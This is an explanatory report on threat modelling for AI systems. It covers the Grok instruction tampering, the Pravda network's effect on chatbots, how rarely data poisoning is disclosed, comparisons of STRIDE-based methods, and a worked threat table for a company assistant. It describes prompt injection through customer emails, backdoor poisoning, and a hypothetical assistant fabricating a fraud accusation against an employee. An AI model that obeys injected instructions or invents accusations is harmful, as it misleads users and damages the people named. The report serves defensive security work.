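Changing a deployed chatbot's instructions can have an effect much like data poisoning. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims about violence against white South Africans in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation and bypassed the usual review. This was a confirmed failure of write access control, though it involved no training data. OWASP advises having different people write, review and deploy such changes, which addresses this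 weakness.

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web involves the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed the network in 2024. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published more than three million articles a year. The sites had few human readers and were awkward to use, so the group suggested that they might be aimed at programs that collect text for AI systems. This is a reasonable guess, but publishing so many articles can also influence search engines.

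Researchers disagree about how much effect the network has had. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots in 2025 on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to the network's articles. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a smaller test of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, sometimes to debunk them.

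The difference is probably largely due to the questions. NewsGuard asked about specific falsehoods, and some of its prompts assumed the falsehood was true or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. This shows how a chatbot responds to someone who already believes a false claim or wants to spread it, but exaggerates how often an ordinary user would see such a claim. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots referred to the network mainly on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered. They concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and that deliberate manipulation had little to do with it. That conclusion is too simple, because a propagandist can deliberately choose subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered.

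Neither test shows that the articles poisoned a model's training. A chatbot that links to an article has usually found it by searching the web while answering, so these cases are closer to poisoning a retrieval store. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking the same questions with web search turned off and comparing models trained before and after the articles appeared.

### Why confirmed poisoning is so scarce

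No developer of a leading language model appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider planted a backdoor in a model it released. Exposed data comes to light much more easily. Security companies look for open storage and can prove that data is exposed by opening the files. Thieves announce what they have taken to pressure the victim to pay. US states also require companies to notify people after many thefts of personal data, and Massachusetts has published Mercor's notification letter. The Grok images also came to light quickly because the chatbot posted them publicly.

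Someone who poisons a dataset has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may never notice a backdoor that ordinary tests don't trigger. If the poisoned examples contain no personal data, a law on data theft wouldn't require the developer to disclose the attack. A developer that finds poisoned examples can often remove them without telling anyone.

Suppose that n incidents occur and that each has an independent probability d of becoming public. The probability that the public hears of none is

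(1 − d)ⁿ

If half of all exposures become public, the chance that five all stay hidden is only 3%. If only one poisoning in 100 becomes public, the chance that 50 all stay hidden is 61%. The two disclosure rates are invented, but a large gap between them is plausible, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare.

Poisoning may be uncommon, since criminals have quicker ways to profit from access to AI companies. After the October attack on LiteLLM, somebody was testing the stolen cloud keys within about four and a half hours to see which AI models they could use, as Martin reports from Wiz's investigation. Lapsus$ put the data it claimed to have from Mercor up for auction. Waiting months for a poisoned model to appear is less attractive. A government that wants to spread propaganda can wait, however, so the behaviour of criminals is weak evidence about that threat.

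Developers could improve the record by publishing how they search their training data for poison and how often they find any. A search that finds nothing is also informative if the developer first plants harmless test examples and shows that its method catches them.

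## Case studies and surveys of threat modelling methods

Incident reports cover past failures, but a team planning a system has to think of failures in advance. Researchers have studied threat modelling methods by teaching them to students, applying them to working systems and asking practitioners for their opinions. The threats people miss are harder to count than the ones they find when there is no full list of a system's threats.

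### Threats that analysts miss

The clearest figures for ordinary STRIDE come from *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen. In a university course, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. Experts compared each team's report with Microsoft's catalogue of example threats for each type of element in a data-flow diagram. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39 that applied. On average, teams found 36% of the applicable threats. A year later, 16 other students analysed a version of the system with sign-in and permission controls and found 31%.

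The students could consult the catalogue's examples while they worked, but the researchers had the impression that the number of possible threats overwhelmed them. Teams spent an average of 25 hours on the task, about half of it writing up their findings, and those that spent longer didn't find more. The students also didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. This is understandable, since about 81% of the threats they reported were correct, and a report can look sound even when it omits most of the threats.

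Professionals might do better than students. But the catalogue was also the benchmark, so the study couldn't count threats missing from it. An older catalogue would omit many of the threats to a system with a language model.

An analyst can apply STRIDE to each element of a data-flow diagram or to each interaction between elements, but it is unclear whether the choice makes much difference. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, compared the two approaches with 45 students. They found no significant difference in accuracy or in correct threats per hour, but couldn't establish that the approaches were equivalent. They didn't measure missed threats, on which the original experiment had found a difference.

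*Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues) compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE in two industrial case studies. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with either method, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones.

### Starting from assets or from attacks

In 2021 Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani adapted STRIDE to machine learning by starting from assets, the things worth protecting, such as training data, labels and the trained model. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, describe the extended method, which they call STRIDE-AI. The analyst works through each asset:

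1. List what the asset is supposed to do and what it must not do.
2. Note which other assets it depends on.
3. Identify the ways it could fail, with their causes and effects.
4. Decide which security property each failure would violate, and look up the matching STRIDE threat.

Flipped training labels, for example, violate integrity, which corresponds to tampering.

Mauri and Damiani also redefine the security properties for machine learning. They call a training set confidential if an observer can learn no more about any record from the trained model than from a model trained with that record replaced by a random one. This is close to differential privacy with an ε of zero. Hardly any useful model could meet it for every record, so it works better as a question to ask about each asset than as a requirement.

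The case study applies the method to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar farms. Devices at each farm sign their measurements, which makes it hard to insert false ones. But the energy company adds the training labels later, so somebody could change the labels without invalidating the signatures on the measurements. The company with the staff assistant would have the same gap if Ana signed the sales documents and another program later marked some of them as approved for fine-tuning, unless those marks were signed too.

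In *ADMIn* (attacks on dataset, model and input), Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024) start from known attacks instead. They argue that an asset-based method is useful to developers but may not be the best choice for organisations that buy AI software. The analyst takes a standard diagram of how developers prepare data, train a model and deploy it, then removes the stages that the system doesn't have and adds any that are missing. The analyst then attaches the attacks that apply to each stage, and can relate them to STRIDE if useful.

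Kumar and colleagues went through this process with the developers of two systems. One was an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photographs. Its data and code were public, so there was nothing to steal, but an attacker could poison its photo collection. The other system detects potholes, and its private training data could be stolen or poisoned. Both systems classify images, so neither was a test of the method on generative AI.

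The pothole case also shows how developers can dismiss a threat too early. They ruled out interception of the system's data because they trusted their cloud provider, an assumption worth recording and revisiting because it could stop being true. Kumar and colleagues also ruled out model theft because the software was open source, which is hard to reconcile with restricting the system to known clients.

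In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) favour starting from assets because AI is moving from standalone applications into agents that act through other software. This seems right for the company's assistant, because new attacks on agents appear all the time and the finance set needs protecting from all of them.

### Catalogues of AI threats

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a short list of risks compiled by security practitioners. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a larger catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It draws on research, demonstrations by security teams and real incidents. The OWASP list helps a team notice that it has missed a type of risk, such as giving an agent too much power. ATLAS helps the team work out how an attacker might get from a customer's email to the finance set. ATLAS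 focuses on attacks, so it is less useful for unintended failures.

Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, built ThreatFinderAI, a tool for looking up relevant threats, because doing this by hand is slow. The user follows seven steps: choose the main asset and security goal, draw the system, confirm its assets, look up possible threats, select the relevant ones, pick controls and estimate the remaining losses. The drawing uses 72 symbols for AI assets, which the program matches with threats from ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

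To test ThreatFinderAI, four experts first analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and identified 44 threats. Seven people with no background in cybersecurity then used the tool to analyse the same platform. Four of them, including a pharmacist who knew little about AI, found every relevant threat.

This is far higher than the students' 36%, but the tasks were different. The tool's catalogue had 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had found, so a participant who accepted every suggestion would have missed none of the 44. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users have to discard less relevant threats, but they don't report how well the participants did this. The experts who wrote the benchmark also judged the results. Still, choosing from suggestions is easier than listing threats from scratch, and that alone could make the tool worthwhile for a small company.

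### Risk scores

A long list of threats is useful only if the team can decide which to deal with first. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, presented a method for this in May. It has the same name as Mauri and Damiani's method but doesn't build on it. The threat modelling has four steps:

1. Draw the data flows from collection to use, and mark the boundaries where the model's unpredictable behaviour matters.
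2. Apply an AI version of STRIDE at each boundary.
3. Draw attack trees, which break each threat down into the steps that could lead to it.
4. Choose controls according to a risk score.

In one adaptation of STRIDE to generative AI, spoofing covers a service that poses as a trusted model, and tampering covers poisoned data or models. Repudiation means losing the record of what led to an output. Information disclosure covers recovering training data, and denial of service covers exhausting the system's computing power. Elevation of privilege covers bypassing the model's safety training.

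The risk score is

R = L × I

where L is likelihood and I is impact, each from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium and anything lower is low. Likelihood depends mainly on how easy the attack is. An attack that takes substantial resources and has no public tools gets a 1, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give poisoning a model's weights as an example. Such an attack can never score more than 1 × 5 = 5, so it always counts as low risk, even if the model approves the company's payments. A team using these scores should review every threat with an impact of 5 separately.

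Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested the method on a chatbot that read customers' emails. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, and about 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they cleaned the retrieved text and marked the emails off from the chatbot's instructions, 15% succeeded. The risk score for hidden instructions fell from 20 (4 × 5) to 10 (2 × 5), but an attacker who can keep trying would probably still succeed. The test had no comparison group. Prompt injection is at the top of the OWASP list, so a team without the new method would probably have found the same problem.

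ThreatFinderAI estimates losses in money, which makes them easier to compare with the cost of a control. Von der Assen and colleagues used it with a law firm that was considering a language model for drafting objection letters. The inputs for loss of customers were zero to five incidents in ten years, at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each. After 100,000 simulations, the tool's middle estimate was about 1.8 million francs. That is surprisingly high, because even five incidents at the midpoint of 300,000 francs would cost only 1.5 million. The firm would need to know how the tool turned the ranges into probabilities before relying on the result. Von der Assen and colleagues accept that there is too little data on AI risks to check such estimates.

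### Three methods on one company's system

The most useful comparison of methods so far, by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, dates from July 2026. They found 337 papers in a research database, kept 137 after screening titles and abstracts, and kept eight after reading those in full. From these eight, they chose three methods: ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI and a framework for AI offered as an online service (AIaaS), which lists STRIDE threats for data, models, processes and their environment.

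They applied all three to a small or medium-sized company's system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and uses customer records to write tailored market reports. The full diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers analysed the four processes that use generative AI and the data flowing in and out of them, then compared the threats they found with the OWASP list.

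| OWASP category | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
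| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |

The researchers found three of the nine applicable categories with the AIaaS framework and four with each of the others. Excessive agency means giving a model more freedom to act than is safe, and unbounded consumption means letting requests use too much computing power.

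The AIaaS framework draws on older research into attacks on machine learning, such as membership inference, which helps explain why it led to no prompt injection threats. This was a serious omission for a system that reads strangers' emails. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that none of the methods has symbols or threats for supply-chain components such as outside AI libraries. This gap is just as worrying, because the intruder got into Mercor through an outside library.

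The table records whether a method led to any threat in a category, not whether it led to the most important ones. The researchers counted only clear matches, which may have made coverage look worse. Limiting the analysis to four processes may also have hidden some supply-chain threats. The researchers credit ThreatFinderAI with the broadest support, but it covered the same four categories as ADMIn and differed mainly in where it placed the threats. Most importantly, they didn't apply ordinary STRIDE to the same system, so the study can't show whether any of the three methods improves on it.

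### The practitioners' view

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven points, including usefulness, effort and how well each fitted their work. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on every point. ADMIn did worse than the others on several, perhaps because much of it concerns attacks on models and the company uses models from an outside provider. All three got their lowest ratings for threats that arise from how people use the system, such as trusting its output too readily.

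The developers most valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoning and leaks of sensitive data. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have noticed on its own the risk of leaks through cloud services. The developers asked for templates, a short training session and a link to the software they already use to assign tasks.

These ratings are first impressions from one team. The developers read a report on the methods but didn't apply them, so their ratings for effort are guesses. The report also included each method's results against the OWASP list, which could have influenced the other ratings. The developers' requests are more reliable evidence, since they know what fits into their working day.

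### Language models as threat modellers

A language model could do some of the work that makes threat modelling slow. Wäspi (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, applies this idea to AI security, and *AegisShield* (2025) uses generative AI to make threat modelling accessible to more organisations. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe a proposal by Jedrzejewski and others in which a language model retrieves relevant documents and updates the threat model as the system changes.

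A fair test of such a tool should count the threats it misses. A language model can easily write a page of plausible threats, and a report can be mostly correct but incomplete, as the students' reports were. The test should use a system for which experts have compiled an unpublished list of threats, because the model may have been trained on published examples. A company also needs to control who can read the resulting threat model, since an attacker could use a good one to find the system's weak points.

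### A threat model of the company assistant

NIST tells developers to include AI threats in their risk modelling. The staff assistant is a small enough example to work through. Suppose the company has followed the all-documents rule and fine-tuned two models, one for everybody on the handbook and one for Ana, Ben and Dev on the handbook and sales sets. The assistant can use finance and personnel documents only through retrieval. The company has also hired a contractor to update its sales documents.

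| Store or flow | Who reads it | Who writes it | Threat | STRIDE type | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | All five employees | Chloe | Somebody uses Chloe's account to insert a false policy | Tampering | A second person approves edits | Errors that the second person misses |
| Sales set | Ana, Ben, Dev, the contractor | Ana, the contractor | The contractor poisons documents | Tampering | Limited account, review, signed versions | Subtle changes that pass review |
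| Customers' letters into the sales set | Readers of the sales set | Any customer | Hidden instructions steer the assistant | Tampering, elevation of privilege | No letters in fine-tuning; no sending to outside addresses | Misleading claims in a letter |
| Finance set | Ben, Dev | Ben, Dev | Ben denies changing a forecast | Repudiation | Separate accounts, append-only ledger | Someone using Ben's unlocked computer |
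| Personnel set | Chloe | Chloe | Eve learns a salary | Information disclosure | Permission check before the search; no fine-tuning | Wrong lists, copies elsewhere |
| Documents into the fine-tuning job | The job | The engineer who selects the files | The job includes finance files by mistake | Information disclosure | An account that can't open finance or personnel files | Budget figures pasted into sales documents |
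| Model weights | The program that runs the model | The fine-tuning job | Somebody swaps in a tampered model | Tampering | Signed hash, checked at start-up | Poison learned before signing |
| Questions to the search program | The search program | The signed-in user | Eve signs in as Ben | Spoofing | A second sign-in factor | A stolen device that is still signed in |
| Retrieved passages into the model | The model | The search program | An oversized document ties up the assistant | Denial of service | Limits on length and time | Long but legitimate tasks fail |
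| Answers | Everyone in the conversation | The model | The assistant invents an accusation against Ben | None fits | Supporting document for any personal claim | Documents that the assistant misreads |
| Logs | Operators | The assistant | An operator reads finance answers | Information disclosure | Same restrictions as the sources; early deletion | Operators who need the logs to fix faults |
| Agent's access to shared folders | The agent | The agent | Eve gets the agent to open finance files | Elevation of privilege | The agent works with Eve's permissions | Errors in those permissions |

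The team should also give each control an owner and a date, because listing controls in a table does not implement them. In *Threat modeling*, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020) count following up on controls as part of the work.

The contractor has to change prices and product descriptions, so the company can't refuse them write access. If the contractor favours one supplier and rewrites some documents to recommend it, the change can affect retrieved answers to Ana, Ben and Dev at once. After the next fine-tuning run, it could stay in the model even if the company restores the old files.

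Limiting the contractor to the files in the work order reduces the damage, but a few hundred documents were enough to plant a backdoor even in pretraining. Ana should also approve each edit before it reaches the retrieval store, and the fine-tuning job should accept only versions she has signed. She may still miss a well-written change, so the company can also ask the old and new models the same questions about suppliers and look for unexplained changes in which ones they recommend. STRIDE also fits this case slightly awkwardly, because tampering usually means changing data without permission. The contractor had permission to edit the file, though not to promote a supplier, so an analyst who looked only for unauthorised edits could miss the threat.

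**Eve's question about salaries.** Eve might ask out of curiosity what a colleague earns, or ask about pay for her own job and accidentally receive someone else's salary. Both are information disclosure threats and the controls in the table apply, so STRIDE works well for this row even when she has no bad intent.

On the scale used by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, the risk without these controls would be 5 × 5 = 25, because asking takes no skill and a leak of personal data has the highest impact. With them, the likelihood might fall to 1 and the score to 5. But one wrong entry in an access control list could raise the score again. The company should therefore add an invented employee with an unusual salary to the personnel set and, after every change to the system, sign in with an account that has Eve's permissions and ask about that employee. This test wouldn't catch a real salary that Chloe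 had mentioned on a handbook page. Eve might also work out a colleague's pay from published pay bands and a job title, which no permission check can prevent.

Ana asks the assistant why a customer's refund is late, and it replies that Ben is under investigation for fraud, a claim that appears in no document. Nobody has posed as another user, altered a file or exceeded their rights, and the assistant hasn't disclosed a secret, because none existed. Mauri and Damiani define authenticity broadly enough to include output that people can trust, so their method could class the accusation as spoofing, but a team is unlikely to look for it in that category.

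The company can require the assistant to find a document supporting any claim about a named person, and to leave the claim out if it finds none. The assistant can also refuse to discuss investigations with anyone who can't open the personnel set. The company also needs a way for Ben to complain, and logs that identify everyone who saw the answer so that somebody can correct it for them. Some risk remains, because the assistant could cite a real document about a fraud inquiry in which Ben was a witness and misread his role.

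### Misuse and failure without an attacker

STRIDE is also poorly suited to cases where a permitted user causes harm without breaking an access rule. For example, Ana could use her own account to ask the assistant for a humiliating poem about Eve, without reading any restricted data.

A data-flow diagram may leave out the person harmed. Its external entities are people or systems that exchange data with the system, so a former employee or a customer's relative wouldn't appear. They may never see what the assistant said about them, so they can't report it. The team should list the people the system can describe as well as the people who use it.

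Mauri and Damiani's questions about failures are a good way to find these cases because they apply even when there is no attacker. The questions cover what an asset must not do, how it could perform an unintended function and whether its failure could harm users. The method is weaker at the next step, where a failure that matches no STRIDE threat could be left out. The company should keep such failures in the table, with separate headings for them and for misuse, because the remedies differ. For example, a supporting document might prevent a false accusation but would not prevent a cruel poem.

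The usual likelihood score doesn't suit these cases either. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz base likelihood on the effort an attack takes, but the assistant can invent a crime without anyone attacking it. The company should instead measure how often such failures happen. If testers ask 1,000 ordinary questions about colleagues and get three unsupported accusations, the measured rate is 0.3%. At 200 such questions a day, the assistant would make about one unsupported accusation every two days.

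### A longer list or a new method

Some practitioners think that ordinary threat modelling can handle AI if the list of threats is long enough. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* supports part of this view, calling traditional security work "more important than ever" and warning that neglecting it makes attacks on AI easier. The incidents at Mercor, 302.ai and Microsoft also fit this view, since they involved a tampered library, open storage and an overly permissive link. People have also adapted STRIDE to other fields rather than replacing it. For example, *AegisShield* describes a version for drone services that puts denial of service first.

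The student experiment is a strong argument against relying on long threat lists. The teams overlooked almost two-thirds of the threats on a list they already had. The experts counted every place where each threat could occur, and the resulting lists averaged 214 entries for the part of the system that a team analysed. Microsoft's early tool generated a very long list for the user to prune, but its successor did not. A longer list helps only with threats that the team would otherwise not have heard of. Some of the developers in the survey, for example, had never heard of prompt injection.

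Supporters of new methods can rightly point out that a routine STRIDE analysis misses how training carries information past file permissions and how a model can do harm without an attacker. But if the team draws training as a process, an ordinary data-flow diagram already shows the path from the personnel set through the weights to Eve. There is also little evidence that specialised methods find more threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe ordinary STRIDE as insufficient for generative AI but didn't test it. None of their three specialised methods led them to supply-chain threats, which ordinary security teams already know about, so a company that replaced its existing method with one of these could end up less safe.

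The company would do better to keep the ordinary diagram and change how it uses it. The team should write down who can read and write each store, follow those permissions through training, and ask of each part how it could do harm if nobody attacked it. The OWASP list is most useful afterwards, as a check for anything forgotten. Having two groups work separately may help more than lengthening the list. If each found 36% of the threats independently, together they would find

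1 − 0.64² ≈ 59%

The real gain would be smaller, because both groups would tend to notice the same obvious threats.

A direct comparison would need fairly few resources. Researchers could give several teams the same system and have some use ordinary STRIDE with the OWASP list and others use ThreatFinderAI. Independent experts could then count the serious threats that each team missed, including failures that involve no attacker.
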